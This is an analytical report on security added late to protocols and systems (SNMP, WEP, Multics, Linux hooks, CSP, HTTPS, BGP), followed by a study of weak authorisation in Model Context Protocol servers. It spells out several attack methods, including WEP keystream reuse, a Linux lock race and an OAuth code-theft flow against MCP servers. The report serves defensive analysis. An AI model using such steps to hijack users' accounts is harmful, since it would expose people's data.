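The table covers only breaches that someone discovered and disclosed. Companies have reasons to say little about breaches, but those that expose personal data are more likely to become public because the law often requires a notice. A state that copied a model's weights would have good reason to keep using them in secret. We therefore can't tell from these cases how often each kind of attack succeeds, or how often a control stops one. The table also relies heavily on victims' accounts, some of which changed as investigators learned more.

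| Missing or inadequate control | Case | Access the intruder used | What the intruder reached | Response and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary between customers' programs and the platform | Wiz's research, 2024 | A customer account, then the platform's own privileges | Potentially other customers' models and data | Companies fixed the flaws; Wiz got past SAP's first fix |
| Not public | Hugging Face Spaces, 2024 | Not public | Probably some customers' secrets | Key management and narrower tokens; result unclear |
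| Limits on what internal credentials could reach | Fireworks, early October 2026 | Internal credentials | Secrets, billing data, datasets and incomplete weights | Containment began on 6 October; an intruder reached Uber's data the next day |
| Separation of development machines from customer data | Fireworks, 24 October | The hosting supplier | More customer data | Tighter isolation; no further successful attack reported by 9 November |
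| Limits on a supplier's use of valid access | Uber | Fireworks' credentials | Driving licence images and details | Uber cut the connection, after the theft |
| Removal of credentials from logs | Cursor | Fireworks' key, then credentials found in traces | Internal services and the extension marketplace | First replacements missed a credential; Cursor then rebuilt the marketplace |
| Protection of transcripts held by a supplier | Notion | Access to Fireworks' systems | Chat transcripts | Notion disconnected and deleted its files, after the theft |
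| Permission for each model | Claude Mythos Preview | A contractor's access | Use of the model, not its weights | Anthropic investigated; result not public |

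## What happened when earlier systems got their security late or incomplete?

The companies hit by the Fireworks breaches changed their controls only recently, so it is too early to judge most of the results. The results are now fairly clear for older systems. Engineers added security to network management, Wi-Fi, operating systems, the web and internet routing at different stages and with different amounts of planning.

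### Network management: a password anyone could copy

Administrators use the Simple Network Management Protocol (SNMP) to read and change the settings of routers, printers and other equipment over a network. Its first version, from the late 1980s, had minimal security. Every message carried a "community string", a shared password that the device checked against its own list. The string travelled as plain text, so anyone who could watch the traffic could copy it and send valid requests.

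The designers knew about this weakness. *Introduction and Applicability Statements for Internet Standard Management Framework* (Case, Mundy and colleagues, 2002) explains that the designers expected a long argument over what proper security should include, and that some users didn't need strong authentication. They therefore left a separate block for authentication in the design to fill in "later", which took more than a decade.

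Engineers produced three security designs between 1991 and 1995, ending with the party-based SNMPv2 of 1993. A party was an identity that a device took on for an exchange, with its own keys and permissions. According to Case and colleagues, all three designs included strong authentication, encryption, access control and remote administration. The party-based version was added late but had most of a security architecture, and it still failed. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets the internet's technical standards, had dropped it by about 1995. Many administrators found it too complicated to set up, and the group that designed its successor made easier setup a written goal.

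Three rival versions followed. SNMPv2c kept the community strings and had the most support, while SNMPv2u and SNMPv2* had real security but lacked consensus. The protocol's other improvements, such as faster retrieval of large tables, therefore spread while still using the old passwords.

SNMPv3, which became a full standard in 2002, combined ideas from the two secure versions. It has a separate architecture document, RFC 3411, which names the threats: altering a message, posing as an authorised user, replaying or reordering messages, and reading them. It leaves out traffic analysis and attempts to overload a device. When a protected request arrives, the device does the following:

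1. It identifies the protocol version and passes the message to the matching security component.
2. It recomputes a keyed hash, which shows that the sender holds the user's key and that nobody has changed the message, and it rejects messages that are too old.
3. It decrypts the message if the sender encrypted it.
4. It checks whether this user may read or change each item requested, given how well the message was protected.

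Keeping these steps separate made later repairs easier. SNMPv3 originally used the weak DES cipher, and the IETF later added the stronger AES without redesigning the rest. But the architecture didn't prevent programming mistakes. In 2008 researchers found that many SNMPv3 products let the sender choose how much of the hash to include, so an attacker could send one byte and guess it correctly about once in 256 attempts.

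Old versions of SNMP were the bigger problem. The IETF declared SNMPv1 and SNMPv2c historic, but Case and colleagues expected vendors to keep selling products that supported them, and noted that the IETF couldn't stop this. They also warned that if a device accepts both SNMPv3 and an older version, an intruder can bypass SNMPv3's security by using the older version with a copied community string.

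### Wi-Fi: early encryption without key management

Wi-Fi's first standard, in 1997, included an encryption scheme called Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP), which was supposed to keep outsiders from reading traffic, changing it or joining the network. *Intercepting Mobile Communications* (Borisov, Goldberg and Wagner, 2001) showed that it did none of the three reliably. Other researchers had begun publishing weaknesses in WEP in March 2000, according to a timeline in Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *WEP security*.

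WEP combines a secret key *k* with a public number *v*, which is meant to change with every packet, to produce a stream of random-looking bits. The sender then combines those bits with the message *P* using exclusive-or (⊕), which gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match:

C = P ⊕ RC4(v, k)

If two packets use the same *v* and *k*, their streams are identical and cancel out:

C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂

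When two messages use the same value of *v*, an eavesdropper who knows or can guess one message can recover the other. Values repeated often because *v* has only 24 bits, or about 16.8 million possible values. A busy access point would use them all in less than half a day. A device that picked values at random would probably repeat one after about 5,000 packets, and some Wi-Fi cards restarted from zero whenever the user plugged them in.

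The standard also didn't specify how to distribute keys. Most networks used one key for everybody, and changing it meant reconfiguring every computer, so Borisov and colleagues expected administrators to leave it unchanged for months. Sharing a key made repeated streams more common and gave every user a copy to leak. Borisov and colleagues mention a group of graduate students who extracted their network's key just to use an unsupported operating system.

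WEP would have been insecure even with better key management, because its checksum could detect accidental errors but not tampering. An attacker could change an encrypted packet and correct the checksum without knowing the key. By changing the destination address, an attacker could make the access point decrypt the packet and forward it to them.

WEP's designers apparently knew that reusing a keystream was dangerous. But the standard only recommended changing the initialization vector *v*, so every compliant receiver had to accept repeats. Borisov and colleagues say the designers could also have learned from IPsec, an earlier security protocol for internet traffic. Including WEP in the original standard didn't help much because its design left out key distribution and misused its cipher.

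WEP's replacement came late but worked much better. An interim upgrade called WPA arrived in 2003 for existing equipment, and WPA2 followed in 2004 with stronger encryption and a defined way to create fresh keys for each connection. From March 2006 the Wi-Fi Alliance, a trade group, required WPA2 in newly certified devices. Networks that kept WEP remained easy to attack. In 2017 researchers found a serious flaw in how WPA2 devices installed keys, but vendors could fix it with software updates.

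### Multics: security from the start

Multics was an operating system for computers shared by many people, some possibly with conflicting interests. Its designers began work in 1965 and made security a main goal from the start. In *Thirty Years Later*, Karger and Schell (2002) look back at the attacks they carried out on it for the US Air Force in the early 1970s.

Some of the Multics design worked very well. The system had hardly any buffer overflows, in which input that is too long spills into neighbouring memory and may let an attacker run their own code. Its programming language made overflows less likely by requiring programmers to set a maximum length for text, and its hardware made them harder to exploit by preventing data from being run as a program.

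Karger and Schell still broke into Multics. They also planted a hidden entrance, or trap door, in the development copy, and the manufacturer, Honeywell, unknowingly shipped it to the Pentagon. They had made it harmless, but changing a single instruction would have turned it into a working attack. Nobody noticed it until about a year after they hinted at it in their 1974 report. They concluded that Multics was significantly better than other systems of its time and safe enough for users who all had Secret or Top Secret clearance, but not for open use.

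The Air Force then paid for late improvements to Multics, including mandatory access controls, which users can't override even for their own files. Honeywell had first declined the work because it thought Multics was already secure enough. It later shipped the new controls to every customer, so application programmers had to make their programs work with them. Karger and Schell say that other manufacturers sold similar controls as optional extras and that many application developers didn't know they existed. Government evaluators gave the improved Multics a fairly high security rating in 1985.

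Karger and Schell also wanted to rebuild Multics around a small, verifiable security kernel. The Air Force ended that project in August 1976, so even the best early design never got the architecture its evaluators thought essential.

Multics is good evidence for planning security early, partly because its original structure made later controls easier to add. But the comparison with other systems relies mostly on the judgement of two people with a stake in the argument. Both had worked on Multics at university, and Schell later helped design one of the security kernels that the paper recommends. Multics also ran at only about 80 sites, so it had far fewer potential attackers than a popular system today.

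### Access checks in the Linux kernel

Linux, which began in 1991, had ordinary file permissions, but some administrators wanted stricter rules. Around 2001, developers started adding Linux Security Modules, a framework of hooks in the kernel (the core of the operating system). At each hook, the kernel calls a security module, which allows or blocks the operation. The framework specified where these checks happen but left the rules to each module, so it was only part of a security architecture.

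Developers placed the Linux Security Modules authorization hooks by hand, deep inside the existing kernel code, rather than checking requests at the system-call boundary, where programs ask the kernel to do things. According to *Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework* (Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang, 2002), checking inside the kernel is faster and more secure, but it is harder to verify that the hooks cover everything.

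Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger (2002), in *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement*, tested hook placement with a tool that examines code without running it. They labelled each sensitive object, such as a file, "unchecked" until it passed a hook. The tool reported every path by which an unchecked object could reach an operation that needed a checked one.

The tool produced 524 warnings across four parts of the kernel, most of them false alarms. Ignoring functions that only counted or initialised objects reduced the number to 126. The researchers showed that one of the remaining problems was exploitable:

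1. A program asks to lock a file, which it identifies by a number.
2. The kernel looks up the number, and the hook approves that file.
3. Another part of the program makes the number refer to a different file.
4. The kernel looks up the number again and locks the second file.

A hook was present, but the kernel could act on a different file from the one the hook had approved, so a user could lock a file without permission, including one that the login program needed. The analysis also found that nothing checked reads of a file once a program had mapped it into memory, so the program could keep reading the file after its permission changed. The developers fixed the locking flaw. They treated the check on repeated reads as optional and documented the exception.

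Zhang and colleagues were surprised to find so few exploitable errors. Their method had blind spots, such as global variables, so it may have missed some. Still, the result suggests that skilled developers can add checks late to a large system and get most of them right. The analysis added about 15 minutes to the kernel build, so developers could repeat it with each new version. The hooks later became part of everyday products such as Android, which has used them to enforce a set of rules called SELinux since 2014.

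### Content Security Policy: a good control with bad settings

Cross-site scripting lets an attacker put a script on someone else's website, for example by hiding it in a comment. Visitors' browsers then run the script as if it belonged to the site. In *Complex Security Policy*, Roth, Barron and colleagues date the development of Content Security Policy (CSP), a remedy for these attacks, to 2010. With CSP, the site sends the browser a list of allowed script sources, and the browser blocks scripts from anywhere else.

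By then, many websites mixed scripts into the text of their pages, and a strict policy would have broken those pages. CSP has an option called "unsafe-inline" that lets such scripts run, but it usually lets an attacker's inserted script run too. Operators could therefore announce a policy and keep their sites working without gaining any protection.

Websites often deployed Content Security Policy (CSP), a browser defense against cross-site scripting, in ways that made it ineffective. In *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!*, Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues (2016) used Google's search index to examine policies from about 1.7 million hosts. They found 26,011 distinct policies and could bypass 94.72% of them. On 99.34% of the hosts with CSP, the policy gave no benefit against cross-site scripting.

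Some policies that avoided unsafe-inline could still be bypassed. A policy that allows scripts from a whole domain also allows any script there that runs commands supplied in the request. Of the 15 domains that operators most often allowed scripts from, 14 had something an attacker could use. Roth and colleagues found that attackers could also get around some apparently secure lists of allowed domains through entries that had expired or that the operator had mistyped.

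Weichselbaum and colleagues proposed trusting individual scripts instead. The site puts a random, single-use value called a nonce in its policy and in each legitimate script. Attackers can't predict the nonce, so the browser won't run a script they insert. A new option, "strict-dynamic", would let approved scripts load others, so developers would have less code to rewrite.

Settings have probably improved since then, but not enough. In June 2026, *Ten Years of Web Security* by Report URI, which sells CSP monitoring, examined 170,057 policies and found unsafe-inline in 46.8%, nonces in 24.7% and strict-dynamic in 1.6%. Modern browsers ignore unsafe-inline when the policy also has a nonce, so the 46.8% figure overstates the problem somewhat. Most sites have no policy at all. CentralCSP's *State of the Web* cites HTTP Archive, a project that measures the web, as finding CSP on 21.9% of mobile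 home pages in 2025.

### Encrypted web traffic

The web opened to the public in 1991 without encryption. Netscape introduced Secure Sockets Layer (SSL), the predecessor of today's Transport Layer Security, in 1995. For about the next 15 years, many sites used encrypted connections (HTTPS) only for passwords and payments, if at all. In 2010 a free browser add-on called Firesheep showed how risky this was by letting people on shared Wi-Fi take over strangers' Facebook accounts with a click.

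Encryption is now nearly universal on the web. HTTP Archive's Web Almanac found it on 89% of mobile home pages in 2022, 95.6% in 2024 and 97.3% in 2025. The 2025 edition also found it on 98.8% of individual requests from mobile pages. Report URI's *10 Years of Web Security* (2026) gives a lower figure, 80.3% of 819,002 sites, but it used a different crawl and measure.

Cost and defaults explain much of this. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit, began issuing free certificates automatically in 2015, and hosting companies started setting up encryption for their customers. In July 2018 Google Chrome began labelling every unencrypted page "Not secure", which made sites without encryption look worse to their visitors.

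Removing unencrypted web connections took longer than adding encrypted ones. In 2009 a researcher showed that an attacker between a user and a website could quietly keep the connection unencrypted, even if the site supported encryption. Since 2012 a site has been able to instruct browsers to refuse future unencrypted connections to it. Google announced in October 2025 that from October 2026 Chrome would ask users for permission before opening unencrypted public sites.

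Web encryption came into use without much of the architecture it needed, which was added as the system grew. Any of hundreds of certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for a site's identity, could issue a certificate for any site. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, created a false certificate for Google, which someone then used to spy on people in Iran. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and Chrome later required authorities to record new certificates in public logs, where a site's owner can spot a false one. Web encryption has largely succeeded at protecting traffic between browser and website, but it was not designed to control what the site does with the data afterwards.

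### Origin checks for internet routes

The internet consists of tens of thousands of networks that announce to one another which addresses they can reach. They use the Border Gateway Protocol, which dates from 1989 and originally had no way to check these announcements. In February 2008 Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan by announcing a route to the site's addresses. The announcement spread abroad, and much of YouTube's worldwide traffic went to Pakistan for about two hours.

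The remedy has an architecture, which the IETF published in 2012. The regional registries that allocate internet addresses also issue certificates to the holders. A holder signs a record that says which network may announce its addresses and how finely that network may divide them. Other networks compare each announcement with the records:

- If it matches a record, it is valid.
- If records cover those addresses but none matches, it is invalid, and the network should reject it.
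- If no record covers the addresses, the result is "not found", and networks normally accept the route as before.

This third result let networks adopt the check gradually, since the internet kept working for those without a record, but it also left them unprotected. Signed records covered more than half of IPv4 routes, the older and more common kind, for the first time in May 2024, according to monitoring by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. That figure doesn't measure how many networks reject invalid routes. Many of the largest carriers reject them, which limits how far false routes spread and protects customers who have done nothing themselves.

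Origin checks on internet routes still give only partial protection. An attacker can put the rightful network's number at the end of a false route, and the check will accept it. A standard for checking the whole path came out in 2017, but hardly anyone uses it. Attackers can also change the records that the origin check relies on. In January 2024 someone logged in to Orange Spain's registry account, which had a weak password, and changed its records. Other networks then rejected some of Orange's genuine routes, and its customers lost service for several hours.

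### The cases compared

The table sorts the cases by when security arrived and whether a full architecture was behind it at the time.

| | With an architecture | Without a full architecture |
|---|---|---|
| **Early** | Multics: better than its contemporaries, but attackers still got in | SNMPv1: anyone watching could copy the password; WEP: failed at all three of its goals |
| **Late** | Party-based SNMPv2: abandoned; SNMPv3: sound, but old versions stayed in use; WPA2: largely successful; route-origin checks: useful but partial | Linux hooks: mostly correct, with some gaps; Content Security Policy: mostly ineffective in 2016; web encryption: nearly universal after almost 30 years |

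Some placements are debatable. Web encryption could move to the left if judged by its current architecture, and SELinux supplied much of what the Linux hooks lacked. Multics never got its verified kernel. Even so, each of the two late groups includes successes and failures. Web encryption succeeded without a complete architecture at the start, and party-based SNMPv2 failed even though it had an architecture.

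These cases can't show how often security added late fails. Researchers write about dramatic failures and unusual successes, while a company that quietly adds a working access check may never publish anything. The measures also differ, since the figures for web encryption and routing count adoption, while those for CSP count policies that an attacker could bypass.

### What seems to help late security work

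Web encryption is especially informative because the basic idea changed little between the years of slow adoption and its rapid spread. Adoption rose after 2010 as certificates became free and automatic, hosting companies turned encryption on, and browsers began to warn about sites without it. Encryption was already late in 2010, so its lateness can't explain the rise.

CSP is a useful contrast to encryption because the same browsers enforce it on the same websites. A hosting company can encrypt a customer's traffic without knowing much about the site, but a good script policy depends on which scripts the site needs, so each operator has to write its own. Report URI similarly distinguishes protections that "improved by default" from those that "stalled without active ownership".

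A safe default therefore has to be one that people will tolerate. If it breaks their site, they will look for a way around it, such as unsafe-inline. The Multics improvements reached everyone because Honeywell included them in the standard product, and application programmers then had to adapt. Requiring them to adapt was easier with a small group of customers than it would be on the web.

Routing all access through one point also helps, because the developer can add a check there without finding every path. SNMPv3 has such a point for requests that use it, and the browser is one for encrypted web traffic. The Linux developers had to put hooks in many places, and one hook approved a file that the kernel might not use. But a single point isn't enough if the rules there are weak. For example, browsers apply CSP policies consistently even when those policies offer no protection.

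A new control is much weaker if the old mode still works. SNMPv3 can't protect a device that still accepts community strings from someone who uses one, and WEP receivers had to accept packets that reused a keystream. Browsers are gradually closing this gap for web encryption. The gap remains in internet routing for addresses without a record, although checking records is still useful for the other addresses. A fallback may be necessary while people switch, but someone has to plan when it will end.

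Ending it requires someone with enough power over those who would prefer to wait. The Wi-Fi Alliance could refuse to certify new devices without WPA2, and browser makers could warn visitors away from unencrypted sites. The IETF could only label old SNMP versions historic. Large carriers have some power, since they can reject invalid routes from their neighbours, but they can't make every address holder sign a record.

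These conditions come from the same cases they explain, so their good fit with those cases doesn't test them. They also overlap. For example, a browser maker can change a default partly because it controls a point that web traffic passes through. Only cases from outside this group could show whether any one condition is necessary.

### Does some security have to come late?

Jeremiah Grossman, a security entrepreneur, argues in *AI Security will be Bolted On* (2026) that late security is unavoidable because nobody can defend against an attack technique that nobody has discovered. He says that cross-site scripting and buffer overflows, for example, became known only after people had built the underlying technologies. He expects the same with AI, and recommends monitoring and restricting the places where it can take actions or read sensitive data. His company sells security scans, so it benefits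 if customers spend money on finding problems in existing systems.

The first formal warning about cross-site scripting appeared in 2000, according to Weichselbaum and colleagues, when the web was already about nine years old. The web's inventors could hardly have included Content Security Policy (CSP), a defense against such attacks, in the original design.

Many of the failures above happened even though people already knew about the threat. SNMP's designers knew that community strings were weak but postponed fixing them. WEP's designers apparently knew that a keystream should not be reused, but their standard allowed it. Buffer overflows were also foreseeable, since Anderson's 1972 report described a similar flaw.

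Karger and Schell claimed in 2002 that there were "few, if any, fundamentally new vulnerabilities" after nearly thirty years. Their 1974 report had predicted several later kinds of malicious software, including a compiler that secretly inserts a trap door into the programs it translates. But their claim depends on what counts as fundamentally new. One could call cross-site scripting an old problem, untrusted input treated as a program, but a browser designer who understood that problem in 1991 still wouldn't have known which scripts to block.

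General protections can help against attacks their designers didn't foresee. Multics prevented data from being run as a program, which blocked many ways of exploiting a buffer overflow, including ones invented later. Least privilege limits the damage from a break-in however the attacker got in.

Grossman's argument is therefore a good reason to expect late controls, but it doesn't justify postponing the architecture, because designers can decide where checks will go, who can change them and how to retire old versions before they know every attack. SNMP's designers left a place for better authentication but didn't arrange for anyone to turn off the community strings once it arrived.

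## How well has authorisation worked since it was added to the Model Context Protocol?

Developers could build Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers from November 2024, but the protocol had no standard method of authorisation until March 2025. A May 2026 study found that about 40% of nearly 8,000 live servers still let anyone use their tools, and that every OAuth server the researchers could fully test had at least one flaw. The delay may not have caused these problems, because many of the servers are probably newer than the standard.

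### Five revisions in under two years

The first version left authentication and authorisation out of the core protocol. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2024), the maintainers were considering ways to add them. In the meantime, a client and server could agree on their own method.

The lack of authorisation mattered little for a server on the user's own computer. *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026) explains that MCP was designed for a single application talking to a local server, and that authorisation was often an afterthought in early deployments. But the first version also let clients connect to servers over the web, so the protocol lacked authorisation for remote servers from the start.

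The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025) records that the March 2025 revision added an authorisation framework based on OAuth 2.1. Clients had to use PKCE, which ties an authorisation code to the client that started the login, and had to send a token with every request. The revision also strongly recommended dynamic client registration, in which a client unknown to the server sends its details, including a return address, and automatically receives an ID. The maintainers reasoned that manual registration would put users off.

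In June 2025 the maintainers separated the MCP server from the authorisation server. Parecki (2025), an OAuth specialist, says this made the protocol more compatible with existing OAuth systems, since MCP servers no longer had to log users in and issue tokens themselves. The June revision also requires clients to name the server they want a token for (*Key Changes*, 2025).

The November edition of *Key Changes* (2025) introduced web addresses as client IDs. It also let servers ask for extra permissions as a task requires them.

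The July 2026 revision made six refinements to authorisation, which Tabata describes:

- clearer rules for finding the right authorisation server;
- a check on which authorisation server sent a login reply;
- a requirement that clients using dynamic registration state whether they are web or native applications;
- a ban on using credentials from one authorisation server with another;
- advice to keep earlier permissions when asking for new ones;
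- instructions for requesting refresh tokens, which let a client continue a long task without another login.

The revision also deprecated dynamic registration, so new software shouldn't adopt it. But under the policy in *Key Changes* for July 2026, a deprecated feature stays in the protocol for at least twelve months. Jaiswal gives 28 July 2027 as the earliest removal date. Even after removal, a server that nobody updates may keep accepting the old method, as network devices kept accepting SNMP's old passwords.

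### Is authorisation still optional?

Authorisation is still optional in the Model Context Protocol. The specification in force since July 2026 has the same rule as the March 2025 version and the June specification, Model Context Protocol (2025). A server that supports authorisation over the web "should" follow the OAuth rules, many of which are compulsory for servers that use OAuth. A server can therefore comply with the protocol without requiring a login, but if it uses OAuth, it must check each token's audience.

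This has confused people who write about MCP. The May 2026 study describes OAuth as mandatory from March 2025, while Jaiswal lists it as a requirement in the July 2026 release candidate. Jaiswal was writing before the final version came out and told readers to check it.

Optional authorisation is reasonable for a server that offers public information, such as a weather forecast. But a developer who forgets to protect a server can end up with the same result as one who deliberately leaves it open. A fail-safe default would refuse access until the developer chose to make the server public.

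### Counting the open servers

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), led by Fudan University in Shanghai, examined what developers had done about authentication. The team searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index machines on the internet, and found 28,715 possible servers. They sent each an MCP greeting and kept the 7,973 that answered correctly. Two researchers checked a random sample of 100 and found one that wasn't an MCP server.

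| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |

The team then looked at a random sample of the open servers. Most seemed to be tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. One was a company's internal customer database, which the owner had mistakenly put online without a login. Anyone who connected could search more than 5,000 records containing names, email addresses, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

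The 40.55% figure therefore overstates the share of servers leaking private data. The study doesn't give the size of its random selection, so readers can't use it to estimate the true share. One exposed database in a sample of 20 would be much more worrying than one in 2,000.

Duplicates may also affect the percentages. The team counted each combination of internet address and port as a separate server, so one service running on several machines could appear several times. When they examined 1,118 of the OAuth servers more closely, they removed 387 as duplicates and found another 32 that needed no authentication. They didn't report a similar check for the other two groups.

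### Nine flaws in 119 servers

The team next tested how well servers had implemented OAuth. They included only the 1,118 of 2,428 OAuth servers that had dynamic registration, because registering by hand with each of the others would have taken too long. After removing duplicates, a few anomalies, and servers that had no login, didn't work or were behind strict company controls, they had 119 left.

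The researchers connected to these servers with a widely used programming assistant and recorded the traffic. Their software searched the recorded traffic for missing protections, then sent altered requests, for example with PKCE removed, to see whether the server would accept them. It raised 379 alerts. The researchers checked each one by hand and rejected 54.

All 119 servers had at least one confirmed flaw. The team sorted the flaws into nine types in four categories.

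| Category | Flaw | Servers affected |
|---|---|---|
| Client registration | Anyone can register a client with any return address | 114 |
| | The server accepts a client ID that nobody registered | 12 |
| Delegated authorisation | PKCE protects the login to the MCP server but not the login to the upstream service | 12 |
| | An attacker can alter a return address stored inside the upstream login request | 7 |
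| Open client environment | The server accepts a login without PKCE, or with a weak form of it | 81 |
| | The consent page doesn't show the return address | 72 |
| Ordinary OAuth mistakes | The server accepts a return address that differs from the registered one | 28 |
| | An authorisation code works more than once | 6 |
| | The value that links a login reply to its request is missing or predictable | 3 |

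Zhou and colleagues report 325 flaws in total, ten fewer than the sum of these counts. Registration flaws affected 96.6% of the servers, open-client flaws 85.7%, ordinary OAuth mistakes 28.6% and delegated-authorisation flaws 15.1%. About a third of the servers had flaws in three or more categories.

The most common flaw lets an attacker receive someone else's authorisation code. The team found it in a server that gives programming assistants access to an application's error reports:

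1. The attacker registers a client whose return address is on the attacker's own website.
2. The server issues a genuine client ID.
3. The attacker puts this ID in a login link and persuades a user to click it.
4. The user logs in and approves the request, and the authorisation server sends the code to the attacker's website.
5. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and can use the server as that user.

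PKCE doesn't prevent this, because the attacker started the login and holds the verifier. The user still has to click the link and approve access, so a clear consent page might stop some attacks.

Flaws can also make one another worse. Another server, which lets assistants edit documents and projects, accepted any return address and didn't require PKCE. An attacker could alter a login link to remove PKCE and send the login code elsewhere, so the stolen code was enough to get a token. For ethical reasons, the team didn't take over real users' accounts and tested complete attacks only in a controlled setting. Its reports to developers led to nine entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, seven of them for the registration flaw.

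### Which flaws come from having many parties?

Zhou and colleagues attribute the first three categories to the way MCP uses OAuth. An ordinary website that offers a "log in with" button usually registers once with a known provider. But an MCP server has to handle previously unknown clients on computers it doesn't control, and often has to log in to another company's service as well.

The delegated-authorisation flaws fit this explanation best because they need at least two logins. In one case, an MCP server for managing databases sent users to an upstream login page through a link. A value in the link contained the address to which the server would later return them, but the server didn't protect that value against changes. An attacker could replace the address, and the MCP server would then forward the user's authorisation code to the attacker. The user would lose control of the account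 even if the upstream service had handled its own login correctly.

Only 81 of the 119 servers used delegated authorisation, so the 18 with these flaws make up 22% of the servers that could have had them. Servers can fix the flaws fairly simply by keeping the return address in their own records and putting only a random label in the link.

Registration flaws also come from dealing with many unknown parties, but the protocol's advice contributed to them. The March 2025 rules required a return address to be on the user's computer or to use an encrypted web connection, and an attacker's website can easily meet the second condition. A developer could therefore follow the advice on dynamic registration closely and still produce the flaw found in 114 servers.

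The researchers recommend limiting return addresses to an approved list. That would block attackers, but it would also block any new web-based client that the list's owner hadn't approved, a restriction dynamic registration was supposed to avoid. Identifying clients by web address is a better compromise. An attacker can still publish a file on their own domain that claims to describe another company's client, but can't publish it on that company's domain. Users still have to notice that the domain is unfamiliar.

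The open-client category is less specific to MCP. Programs on a user's computer can't keep a long-term secret, so they depend heavily on PKCE, but phone apps have had the same problem for years. An earlier study, OAuch, tested 100 ordinary OAuth providers. Zhou and colleagues report that it found 97 left at least one threat unaddressed, and that attackers could weaken PKCE at 43% of the providers that supported it.

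The MCP servers did worse on PKCE, at 68%, although the two studies chose servers differently. All of the MCP servers had at least one flaw, but so did 97% of the servers in the other study. Much of the headline result therefore reflects how often developers get OAuth wrong, with or without AI agents.

### How far the results apply

The 119 servers are about 5% of the OAuth servers found, and the team didn't choose them at random. All of them supported dynamic registration, which 54% of the OAuth servers didn't advertise, so the 96.6% figure for registration flaws can't apply to OAuth servers in general. The researchers also note that all 1,118 OAuth servers advertised dynamic registration and take it as a sign that developers use it by default, but they had selected those servers because the servers advertised it.

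The selection probably also left out some safer servers. The team excluded 316 servers because of strict company access controls, and the search engines may miss servers on private networks or behind firewalls. Companies that control access this strictly might also be more careful with OAuth, though this is a guess.

The study came out two months before the July 2026 revision. Some of the vulnerabilities it reports have 2025 catalogue numbers, which suggests that part of the testing happened when the November 2025 revision was very new or not yet published. The study therefore provides little evidence about servers that follow the current rules. The registration result may improve as developers move to web-address IDs, but the refinements don't obviously help with the 81 servers that failed to enforce PKCE, because clients were already required to use PKCE in March 2025.

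### Later counts

Later figures seem to conflict because they measure different things. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, searched eleven sources in July 2026 and confirmed 640 servers. Of the 414 he tested fully, 91.8% had no OAuth. That share includes servers that used fixed tokens or API keys, and the 414 exclude servers that demanded a login at first contact. On 21 July, he found that 106 of 464 servers let anyone call their tools without a credential.

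*MCP Server Security Best Practices & OAuth Guide (2026 Data)* (Aleinikov, 2026) gives more recent figures from AllMCPs, a directory that contacts the servers it lists. On 30 November, 53% of the 8,774 hosted servers in the directory returned a list of their tools to anyone who asked.

| Source | Servers counted | Without authentication | With OAuth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, May 2026 | 7,973 found through search engines | 40.55% | 30.45% |
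| Padilla, 21 July 2026 | 464 that completed an MCP greeting | 23% allowed tool calls | Not given for this group |
| Aleinikov, 30 November 2026 | 8,774 in a public directory | 53% listed their tools | 34% |

The rise from 40.55% to 53% doesn't show that security got worse, because a server can list its tools publicly and still require a login before anyone uses them. Fixed tokens and API keys fell from 29% to 6%, probably because of which servers were sampled. Someone running a private server with one password has little reason to advertise it in a directory. The OAuth share was slightly higher in November, but the samples differ so much that the increase may mean nothing. Padilla's last scan was on 24 July, so only Aleinikov's figures come from after the July revision.

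Some published counts are harder to interpret. Techzine's *Rapid adoption of AI agents exposes structural weakness in MCP* reports that a scan found 1,862 servers without authentication, but not how many servers it examined. Automated security scores need even more caution. *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (Schipper, 2026) describes a July study that found existing scanners labelled 96.89% of MCP servers risky on unreliable evidence. Schipper's own scanner puts 63% in its lowest-risk category. The Fudan team's OAuth results are more trustworthy in this respect because people checked every alert.

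None of these studies followed the same servers before and after March 2025, so they can show how common a fault was on a particular date, but not how many developers added authorisation because the protocol began to support it.

### Does MCP need a new architecture?

Some researchers think MCP's problems come from its design. Padilla calls the lack of authentication "structural, not accidental". He says the easiest way to create a server is a one-line command that produces an open web service by default. He compares this to Elasticsearch and Redis, two data-storage systems that also accepted connections from anyone by default and later needed widespread repairs. He wants MCP's software kits to turn on OAuth for every web server unless the developer explicitly disables it.

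Techzine blames the late arrival of security controls, which it says became available only after companies had built MCP deeply into their production systems. This may well be true of the earliest servers, but it doesn't explain the problems with new ones. The protocol got its authorisation framework less than five months after its release, while SNMP's users waited more than a decade for a lasting secure version.

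Much of MCP's growth has also happened since then. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that downloads of MCP's software kits quadrupled in 2026 to more than 400 million a month. Aleinikov's data includes 19,316 listings that the directory added in September 2026. The directory later removed 16% of them as spam or duplicates, but the rest make up nearly half of its 33,294 entries.

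Some of those servers may be older than their listings. Still, 42% of the servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July were gone three days later, so the population seems to change quickly. Developers who created open servers in 2026 could have used OAuth from the start. Optional authorisation and open defaults explain their choices better than the date authorisation was added.

MCP leaves developers to decide how a server stores its credentials and what privileges it has in the database or service behind it. Akamai's *One Is a Fluke, 3 Is a Pattern* describes a review of about 300 official servers that found serious flaws in the servers for three widely used data products. The server for Apache Doris, a database system, verified each user's token and checked each query, but an attacker could still insert database commands. Better authorisation between the client and the MCP server wouldn't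 have fixed that flaw.

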